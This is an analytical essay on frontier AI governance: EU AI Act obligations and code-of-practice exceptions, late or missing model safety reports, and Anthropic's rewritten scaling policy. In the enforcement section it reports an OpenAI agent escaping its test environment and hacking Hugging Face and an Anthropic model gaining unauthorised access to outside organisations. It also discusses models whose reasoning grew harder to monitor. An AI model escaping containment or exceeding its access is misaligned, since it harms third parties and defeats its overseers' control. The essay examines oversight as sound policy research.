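The reasons for exempting research are also weaker for the most capable models. Someone could steal the weights before release, and a model with access to a company's systems could cause damage without reaching a customer. Asking a developer for a short, dated statement of why it considers such a model to be still in development would take very little effort. It would give an authority something to check, which Article 2 does not currently provide.

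## The EU code of practice: departing from the listed measures for frontier models

Articles 51 to 55 of the AI Act apply to any developer that releases a frontier model in the EU. They cover general-purpose models regardless of what products companies build on them, and the Digital Omnibus did not postpone them. The provider of a hiring tool can keep its reasons for claiming exemption on file until an authority asks for them, but a frontier developer that follows the EU's code of practice has to send some of its reasons to the AI Office around the time it releases the model.

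### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

Article 51 presumes that a model is capable enough to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue at the same time that its model is an exception, for instance by showing that it trained the model inefficiently and that the model performs much worse than others below the threshold.

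The Commission decides whether the developer's argument is good enough, and if not, the full set of duties applies. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, describes release from these duties as a waiver from the AI Office. The developer therefore carries the burden of persuasion from the start, unlike a provider that claims the high-risk exemption.

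For a model below the threshold, the Commission has to show that the model poses systemic risk. It can designate the model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, an alert needs a simple majority of the panel and must include a justification and the relevant facts. The developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons.

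### Two routes to compliance

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but gives little detail on how. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments for meeting these duties. A developer that does not follow the code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

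The Commission's guidelines suggest that a developer that hasn't signed the code carry out a gap analysis, comparing its own measures with the code's. The code therefore serves as the list of expected measures even for companies that refuse to sign it. For example, a developer that used an internal team where the code calls for outside evaluators would list the difference and explain why its arrangement still satisfies Article 55. The guidelines also warn that a developer that hasn't signed may face more requests for information and access to its models, because the AI Office will know less about how it complies.

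By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the others are smaller companies whose models the safety chapter may not cover. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show its compliance with the transparency and copyright rules by other means. Meta declined to sign. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list, although the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) also assesses them against the code's provisions on outside evaluation.

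CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the "presumption of conformity" a strong incentive to sign the code. Under this presumption, regulators will assume that a company that follows the code complies with the Act. However, the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission can still find against a signatory.

### How this differs from comply or explain

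The EU code resembles comply or explain in Britain, but the two systems differ at almost every step.

| Step | British governance code | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the code | Listed companies must comply or explain | Developers may sign, or satisfy the Commission another way |
| Departing from it | Any provision, for any reason the company publishes | Certain measures, mostly on grounds set by the code |
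| Who reads the reasons | Shareholders and their advisers | The AI Office, usually in confidence |
| When they arrive | In the annual report | By release for most, sometimes up to 15 business days later |
| If the reasons are poor | Shareholders can vote against directors or sell | The Commission can investigate, order changes and impose fines |

In the European system, explanations go to the AI Office, which has more power over their wording than the many readers of explanations in the British system. An empty explanation should therefore be riskier in Europe, provided the AI Office has time to read it. But a developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval and defend its reasons afterwards.

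### What a signatory may leave out

The safety chapter's exceptions are scattered through its commitments and appendices, and some require much more explanation than others. In the table, "Model Report" means the confidential safety report that a signatory sends to the AI Office, and "framework" means the signatory's frontier safety framework.

| What the signatory leaves out | When the code allows it | What it must write |
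|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation before release (Appendix 3.5) | The model is "similarly safe or safer", or the search for evaluators failed | A justification in the Model Report |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release (Measure 3.5) | The model is similarly safe or safer | A justification of that claim in the Model Report |
| A listed security measure (Measure 6.2) | An alternative achieves the same objective | A justification in the Model Report |
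| All the security measures (Commitment 6) | The model is less capable than one that anyone can download | No specific justification |
| Risk tiers based on capabilities (Measure 4.1) | Tiers do not suit the risk, and it is not among four that the code specifies | A justification of the other criteria in the framework |
| A step in its own framework (Measure 1.3) | The code names no grounds | The reasons, in an assessment at least every 12 months |
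| The six-monthly update of a top model's report (Measure 7.6) | The model has not changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or it is similarly safe or safer | A justification only for a claim of similar safety |
| The full Model Report on release day (Measure 7.7) | The AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith | An interim report with its reasons for going ahead |
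| A public summary of the Model Report (Measure 10.2) | Publication is unnecessary for managing the risk, or the model is similarly safe or safer | A justification only for a claim of similar safety |

The four specified risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Smaller companies can give less detail in their Model Reports.

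The security rule is the closest to ordinary comply or explain. As in British nuclear regulation, a developer may replace a listed measure with a different one, but generally not with one that gives weaker protection. For example, one listed measure is a competitive bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who find flaws in its software. A developer could instead hire several independent teams to attack its public systems, but it would have to show that this checked the software as well as a bounty would.

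The code is much less demanding about the safeguards built into a model. It gives examples, such as removing dangerous material from training data, filtering the model's answers and releasing it first to vetted users, but makes none of them the default. A developer must describe the safeguards it adopted and their limitations, and justify its overall conclusion that the risk is acceptable. It does not have to explain, for example, why it left dangerous biology papers in its training data. This is defensible while experts still disagree about which safeguards work best, but it means a developer can leave out a promising safeguard without mentioning it.

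A company's reasons for breaking its own framework may also be hard to find. Signatories must record these reasons, and they must plan remedies if the problem could recur. They must send the AI Office the framework and its updates, but the code does not expressly require them to send the assessment that contains the reasons, so the office may have to ask for it.

### Skipping the outside evaluators

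Suppose a developer has released Model A after a full risk assessment and wants to release Model B, a smaller and cheaper version, without outside evaluation. The developer has to compare the two models separately for each systemic risk.

First it needs a "safe reference model". Model A qualifies if the AI Office has received its Model Report, the developer knows enough about how it works, and there is no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The developer must then show three things about Model B:

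1. It does not foresee any materially different way in which Model B could cause the harm.
2. Model B scores no higher than Model A on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or a small gain that does not materially increase the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, such as weaker safeguards or a new design, could foreseeably make Model B materially more dangerous.

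If Model B scores 55% on a biology benchmark and Model A scores 62%, the developer may be able to skip outside evaluation of Model B for biological risk. The lower score would not be enough to justify this if the developer gave Model B weaker protection against biological misuse. If Model B also scores 57% on a hacking benchmark where Model A scored 48%, it still needs outside evaluation for cyberattack risk.

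This is a sensible way to avoid repeating tests on a weaker model, but it has two weaknesses. Any model released before the code's publication in July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the code's full assessment. The code also does not clearly stop a developer from using Model B as the reference for Model C, and Model C for Model D. Each gain might be immaterial while the total was not. The code's safety margin for uncertainty helps only if developers apply it to the whole chain.

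A developer would find it hard to use a competitor's model as the reference. It would need everything necessary for a full risk assessment of that model, including its weights, which competitors rarely share. This largely rules out a marginal risk argument here, which claims that a model adds little danger because other developers' models already pose it. The code does accept such an argument for security. A developer need not protect a model to the code's standard if the model is weaker than one available free, because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

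If Model A later loses its status as a safe reference, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped for Model B.

The other exception applies when a developer has searched early and still failed to appoint a qualified evaluator. How often this happens will depend partly on who counts as qualified. In July 2026, the AI Office presented 19 organisations with a draft system for scoring evaluators' expertise and independence, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A strict standard would protect the quality of the tests, but it would also leave fewer evaluators to choose from, making it easier for a developer to say that it found nobody. Publishing the scores would help the AI Office check that claim by showing which evaluators the developer could have asked.

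### Who sees the justification

In its Model Report, the developer must explain how Model B meets the conditions for going without outside evaluators. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those that national security law requires. If the office accepts a delay to the full report, the interim report must explain why the developer considers the risks acceptable and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision to release. The interim report can omit the separate justification for having no evaluators, which the developer can submit up to 15 business days after launch.

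The public may not see a developer's reasons for leaving out a test. Signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only as far as managing systemic risk requires, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. A summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but it does not have to repeat the reasons for missing tests. If Model B is similarly safe or safer, the developer does not have to publish a summary. A researcher who finds no outside evaluation of Model B online therefore cannot tell whether the developer used an exception, broke the code or kept the results private.

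### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. If it doubted the developer's claim about Model B, it could demand documents under Article 91 and test the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it could order the developer to reduce the risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) explains that a structured dialogue usually comes first, and that the Commission can make promises from that dialogue binding. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. They also apply to false or misleading answers to a request for information, so a developer that invents a better reason after the AI Office starts asking risks a fine.

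According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission still starts with technical discussions with developers and may use its formal powers when those are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how much access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. These questions concern the measure that Appendix 3.5 makes the default. Some leading developers were not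 included in this first round because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. In November the Commission asked both companies for more information, including how they had changed their risk assessments and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

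These cases may be decided under the research exemption in Article 2(8) before anyone considers the companies' reasons. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, who says that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. A Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. Scannell's reading is closer to the text of the exemption, but it would give the AI Office no authority over the containment of an unreleased model, even after the model had harmed people in the EU.

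By early December 2026, no developer appeared to have published a justification under the code for not using outside evaluators, and the Commission had not announced rejecting one. The finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's documents were insufficient shows that the AI Office will reject an inadequate account, but not what it would accept as a good reason for leaving out a measure. Other developers cannot learn from the exchange because it is confidential.

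### Disclosing choices as choices

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the code misses many important decisions. Developers decide what counts as safe, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and they often present these judgements as technical methods. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public list of the points in a model's life where developers make such judgements. Developers would state what they chose at each point and on what principle, but the office would not prescribe the choice.

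One of Martino Lena's examples is OpenAI's testing of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refuses a dangerous task, so the tester cannot tell whether it could have done it. OpenAI counts these refusals as successes, which avoids underestimating the danger. If a model completes 40 out of 100 tasks, fails 30 and refuses 30, its score is 70% when refusals count as successes and 40% when they count as failures. A developer that required extra safeguards at 60% would need them only under the first method. OpenAI disclosed its method, but she objects that its system card does not distinguish this choice from a purely technical one.

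OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, and said it would not accept any further loss of monitorability. This is close to a published justification for leaving out a safety measure, although the code lists monitoring a model's reasoning only as an example of a safeguard. Better measurements could show how much monitoring had deteriorated, but someone would still have to decide how much was acceptable. The Commission's questions in November also covered reports that new models are harder to monitor.

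Her third example is Anthropic's decision not to give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. This would not necessarily count as an omission under the code, because the code requires qualified outside evaluators but does not specify which ones. A developer that used a different evaluator would only have to explain its choice in the Model Report.

The AI Office can demand somewhat more than Martino Lena says. The code already requires developers to keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments, and to justify their choice of a particular process if they rely on it to comply. The office can ask for both, but it has to know what to ask about, and each developer organises its records in its own way. With a common list, the office could see, for example, that four developers count refusals as successes and a fifth does not, and ask the fifth why. The list would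 also stop a developer from reducing what it has to explain by writing a less detailed framework.

The proposal would still only require developers to explain their choices. They could fill in each entry with stock phrases, as many British companies do, unless the AI Office sometimes rejected an answer.

### Confidentiality and workload

Developers have good reasons to keep some choices private. A public statement that a company does not use a certain security measure could help a thief, and a detailed account of a weak safeguard could help someone get around it. Under the code, the full report therefore goes to the AI Office, which must protect confidential information, and developers may cut material from the public version. Confidentiality is a poor reason to hide how a developer scores refusals, since an attacker would learn almost nothing from it. The public list could include choices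 like this and leave security details to the confidential report.

The workload is a harder problem, particularly for the AI Office. More declarations from developers would not help the office if it cannot check the ones it already receives. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a report by the nonprofit Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Uuk describes an open letter from Pour Demain and other groups, who complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They called for the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about evaluation results.

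The extra writing would require little effort from developers compared with the evaluations, but dozens of compulsory entries could take safety staff away from testing. The AI Office could start by making entries compulsory for a few choices that can change whether a model counts as dangerous, such as how to score refusals and when to stop testing, and add others once it has shown that it reads the entries.

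## Model releases without a safety report

Two years before the EU code appeared, leading AI developers had promised to publish safety reports with their models. These promises made publication the default, but a company that published nothing did not have to explain why. Several companies then released models with a late report or none, and most gave a reason only after journalists or campaigners asked.

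### What the companies promised

In July 2023, Google, OpenAI and other developers promised at the White House to produce a report for every major public release of a model more powerful than the state of the art at the time. According to *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), Google agreed that these reports should cover its safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations and the results of adversarial testing. In October 2023, Google and others accepted a G7 code of conduct under which they would publicly report the capabilities and limitations of advanced systems.

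xAI did not join the White House commitments, but it did sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised to be open about their risk assessments and about any part that outsiders played in them. They could withhold details if publication would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. Even then, they were supposed to share the details with their home governments.

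The table lists seven cases in which a developer appeared to fall short of these promises or of its own framework. xAI now trades as SpaceXAI.

| Release | What the developer had promised | What was missing | Reason, and when it came | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A report on each major release (White House) | Any report at launch | "Forthcoming" (2 April); the model was only a preview (mid-April) | Published a six-page card after three weeks |
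| OpenAI, GPT-4.1, April 2025 | The same | Any report | "Not a frontier model" (the week of release) | Said it had no plans to publish one |
| xAI, Grok 4, July 2025 | Openness about risk assessments (Seoul) | Any report at launch | None from the company | Published a card dated 20 August |
| Google, updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, 12 February 2026 | New evaluations after a material gain in performance (own framework) | Published risk evaluations | Earlier evaluations applied; then, Google had run extra ones (both after questions) | Released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a card a week later |
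| xAI, Grok 4.20, public beta in February 2026 | Openness about risk assessments (Seoul) | A card when the beta opened | None known | Published a card dated 7 April |
| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5, 8 July 2026 | The same | A card at launch | None known | Published a card dated 14 July |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, June to September 2026 | A risk tier in each of four categories (own framework) | The tiers | A different framework is the foundation of its approach (September) | Said it was confident that it complied with the law |

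### "It is only a preview"

Google presented Gemini 2.5 Pro as its most capable model yet. When Fortune asked about the missing safety report, a spokesperson replied that Google had tested the model before release. Google later published a short model card, which Kahn and Nolan (2025) describe in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Google was still calling the model a preview and said a fuller report would come with the final version. In the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated in May, Google promised one detailed technical report per model family, after general availability.

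The White House promise covered public releases and made no exception for previews. People could already use Gemini 2.5 Pro through two Google products, and the company was offering it widely to American college students. A preview can also last as long as the developer likes, so a promise that applies only after the preview ends has no fixed deadline.

There are good reasons to release a model in stages. Techsoma quotes Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, as saying that the company was still working out how to release models and get the most useful feedback. That is a reason to launch early, but it does not explain why Google held back results it already had. If the tests were complete, writing up the results for launch would have taken a few days. If they were not, Google released its best model before it finished testing it. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and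 Technology, a think tank, suspected that either the testing was unfinished or Google had a new policy of withholding results until the full launch.

Bankston also worried about the plan for one full report per model family. Developers often train a model further for a purpose such as coding or cybersecurity, and the new version can behave quite differently from the one in the report.

### "Not a frontier model"

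OpenAI said it published no safety report on GPT-4.1 because its reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks. This reason fits the White House promise fairly well, because the promise applied only to models beyond the state of the art. It fits the G7 code less well, since GPT-4.1 was clearly an advanced system even if OpenAI had better ones.

OpenAI's reason is weaker as an argument about safety. The company advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, an earlier model that had tested below its danger threshold for some risks, so readers could not tell whether the new model had crossed that threshold. The EU code, published three months later, has an exception for models that are "similarly safe or safer". This is a stricter version of OpenAI's argument, and a model would not meet it by scoring below o3 on "many" benchmarks.

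OpenAI has since published the *GPT-Live System Card* (July 2026), which covers two voice models that are not obviously at the frontier.

### "The earlier evaluations still apply"

Deep Think is a mode in which Gemini spends longer reasoning about hard problems. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher reports that the updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises.

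Google's framework had committed it to new evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any. A spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a further question, the spokesperson added that Google had run extra safety tests and that these supported the launch.

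Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released seven days later, did have a model card. Swagath (2026) describes the upgraded Deep Think as the technical foundation for that model in *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro AI model across major platforms*. If so, users had probably been using a new model for a week while Google cited the evaluation of the old one.

A better score on abstract puzzles does not show that a model has become more dangerous, and some of the gain may have come from the extra reasoning time. But Google had chosen a rise in performance as the trigger, and it is hard to call this rise immaterial. The statement about extra tests is a better defence, because the commitment Gallagher quotes is to evaluate rather than to publish. Google may have kept that commitment, but outsiders have only its statement as evidence. Google did publish *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, which covers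 benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, physics and chemistry.

### Silence, and an exception for coding

xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether a report on Grok 4 existed. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless" and asked which tests xAI had run, and whether the results called for more safeguards. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appeared about six weeks after the model did.

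xAI was more forthcoming about Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model it released that August. A week earlier it had published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. The new model's rate was 71.9%. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the reasons on the model card: Grok Code Fast 1 was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields, and xAI did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant.

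This was at least a written reason for the omission, and readers could compare it with a number. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when the model acts on its own, as coding agents do. The objection is strong, and xAI could have avoided the problem by writing an exception for coding models into the framework before it had a model that needed one.

### "Another framework covers this"

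By 2026 the argument was about what safety reports contained rather than whether they existed. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which California's new law on frontier AI required. Nolan and Forlini (2026) explain in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's system cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not assign these tiers.

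OpenAI replied that an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted the regulations. The cards did report tests under the older policy, and OpenAI gave Astra the highest cyber rating, so readers lost little information about cyberattack risk. But the Midas Project points out that the older policy has no assessment for loss of control, so for that risk readers got neither a tier nor a substitute assessment. This gap was serious because OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment that summer.

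OpenAI's reason is also hard to reconcile with a promise to assess every new model. If the tiers were only a way to describe existing work to regulators, they should have been easy to fill in.

### After reporting became a legal duty

California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) expect government bodies to back up this approach by checking companies' claims. The table compares some prominent releases before and after the law took effect.

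| Safety report | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published with the model | o3 and o4-mini, Grok 4 Fast, Grok 4.1, Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Published late | Gemini 2.5 Pro (three weeks), Grok 4 (about six weeks), OpenAI's Deep Research (weeks) | Grok 4.5 (six days), Grok 4.20 (about seven weeks after the beta opened) |
| No report of its own | GPT-4.1 | Updated Gemini 3 Deep Think |
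| Published without promised content | – | GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra |

The clearest improvement came before the law took effect. xAI published model cards for Grok 4 Fast in September 2025 and Grok 4.1 in November. Google published a model card for Gemini 3 Pro in November, along with a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on the most severe risks. Companies had known since September 2025 that the law was coming, so they may have prepared early. But they had also faced months of bad press, and the EU code had appeared in July. These three pressures came within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each one mattered.

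There is also no control group like the one in the antibiotic trial. The same few companies faced the same criticism and the same laws, and each releases only a handful of major models a year. A general trend towards fuller reporting would therefore look just like an effect of the law.

The list of cases is also incomplete. Most were found because a journalist or campaigner noticed something missing, and people probably looked harder in 2026 because a suspected breach of the law is more newsworthy than a broken promise. Google DeepMind's public list of *Model cards* gives the date of each card's latest update, which may be long after the card first appeared. The dates on xAI's cards have the same problem. The seven-week gap for Grok 4.20 also depends on counting a public beta as a release, an issue Google also raised about its preview.

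A legal duty to report has not ended late or incomplete reporting. SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 without a model card six months after the law took effect, although it had written its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) to comply with that law. SpaceXAI later published the *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) and described the card's primary purpose as detailing the model's capabilities. The card reports tests on hacking, biology and attempts to get around the safeguards, but it has no section on harmful manipulation, which the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) had covered three months earlier. SpaceXAI does not explain the change in the card's introduction.

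A law that requires a report may change what companies leave out. A missing report is obvious on launch day, but people can notice a missing risk tier only by reading the model card alongside the framework. British companies that wrongly claim to follow the whole governance code are hard to catch for the same reason.

### Rating the published commitments

Two projects have scored what developers promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group SaferAI, scores the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The study publishes all 780 scores with supporting quotations and reasoning, so readers can check them.

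The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company whose framework matched the highest score any company received on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

That weakens the excuse that stronger commitments are impractical, since at least one competitor has already made each of them. Adopting them all might still be hard for a single company. The gap was widest for governance, where the best practices added up to 75% and the median was 20%. Companies could close much of it by copying ordinary arrangements from other industries, such as having an executive in charge of risk. The best practices in risk analysis reached only 39%, partly because the methods are still immature.

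Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. A promise only to consider a pause doesn't require a company to explain why it didn't pause.

Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F, and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The reviewers chose their own weights within each of six subject areas, and the institute averaged their grades, so the results depend more on individual judgement than SaferAI's do.

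Both projects assess companies' documents much more than their conduct. SaferAI scored only the frameworks, and warns that these may not reflect what companies do. A company could raise its score by adding a commitment that it later ignores. A specific framework also makes failures easier to see. Critics could challenge Google over Deep Think and xAI over its coding model because both companies had written down a test that outsiders could apply.

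The index goes somewhat further by including safety benchmarks and real incidents, and its grades for risk assessment are meant to reflect tests that companies carried out rather than ones they promised. But the reviewers had to rely largely on public documents and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. They could give little credit for tests that companies did not report, so a poor grade for risk assessment may mean either that a company did not test its models or that it did not publish the results.

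## Anthropic's scaling policy: publishing reasons for going ahead

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. The old policy committed the company to pause if a model became too capable for its safeguards. Under the new one, Anthropic can usually continue but has to publish its reasons.

### The promise to pause

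The first version, from September 2023, matched capability levels with sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model was about to reach a new level before the matching safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop developing and deploying it until they were. Anthropic introduced the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. They include filters that block help with biological weapons, vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and controls against theft of the model weights.

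Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he explains that he wanted these policies partly as "forcing functions" that would make developers work urgently on safeguards. A company that has publicly ruled out training its next model without a certain safeguard has a strong reason to finish that safeguard on time.

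Anthropic's promise to pause had an escape clause in a footnote, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor bringing the world close to catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could do so if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still thought the pause was binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

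Anthropic had also relaxed rules it found hard to keep. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) disclosed four lapses from the policy's first year, on a web page it still updates. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests could not establish the required safety margin between a model and the next threshold. Anthropic explained each lapse and judged that none had created more than minimal risk. It released these explanations with a new policy that extended the testing interval from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Its reason for the longer interval, that rushing makes tests worse, was sensible, but a promise to pause is weaker if the company can loosen the conditions for pausing whenever it misses them.

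By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold. One threshold was for AI that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and crossing it would have required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. Two weeks later, version 3 of the policy removed both the threshold and the requirement.

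### Plans and recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to implement whatever its competitors do. A second list covers what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic recommends this second list to the industry but does not promise to follow it.

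Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations to the industry differ most for the most capable models. If a model could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on early detection. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers would not become significantly more dangerous by using or stealing the model. Making that argument would probably require security close to RAND Security Level 4, a standard designed to stop state-backed thieves.

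In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that if the second list describes what safety requires, anything less must be insufficient. That follows from Anthropic's own description of the list. Anthropic replies that it could not make the world safe by being the only company to follow the list, because a less careful competitor could still cause the catastrophe.

The rewrite reversed the default for these stronger safeguards. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection, which it could lower if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower level and promises to raise it only if competitors raise theirs or if Anthropic has a clear lead. If nobody gives a reason either way, development now continues past the threshold, whereas the old policy would have stopped it there. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, so the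 change affects future models.

### What a Risk Report has to explain

In place of the pause, Anthropic promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. It also maintains a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". The policy requires the Risk Reports to cover several kinds of omission.

| What Anthropic has left out or changed | What the Risk Report must contain |
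|---|---|
| A safeguard it recommends to the industry | Whether it has crossed the relevant threshold and, where relevant, whether it meets the standard |
| A safeguard it described in an earlier report | Any noteworthy change or deviation, even a temporary one, and the effect on overall risk |
| A goal on its roadmap | Any failure to meet the goal, and any change to the goals |
| Reporting on a risky internal model before its staff used it | How it decided to use the model, and whether the decision still looks reasonable |
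| Part of the public report | A note of each redaction, if possible with a brief reason |

The report must also explain whether the benefits of Anthropic's work justify the remaining risks, and if so why. A British nuclear operator has a much more demanding task, because it must explain why it left out each particular measure. Anthropic could write that its security falls short of Level 4 and that the benefits of its models outweigh the danger, without estimating what Level 4 would cost or how long it would take to build.

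The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how general a published reason for going ahead can be. It rates the risks in four categories, from "very low" for automated research to "low" with substantial uncertainty for new biological and chemical weapons. It concludes that Anthropic's work is worth its risks to society because that work keeps the company able to pursue "potentially beneficial activities". The report spends four pages on those activities, which include safety research and informing the public about AI, but less than a page on weighing them against the risks. An argument from the value of staying at the frontier would support almost any release that helped Anthropic stay there. Because it is so general, the argument is adequate only while the risks really are low.

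Anthropic has had little need so far to apply the rule on missed goals. It reported in April 2026 that it had met two roadmap goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met a third in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways around its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic did not have to explain a missed goal in any of these updates.

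### Filters that were off for eleven months

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a much more specific omission. Anthropic's plan and its recommendations to the industry call for restrictions that stop models from helping people make known biological weapons. But between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the filters and the logs.

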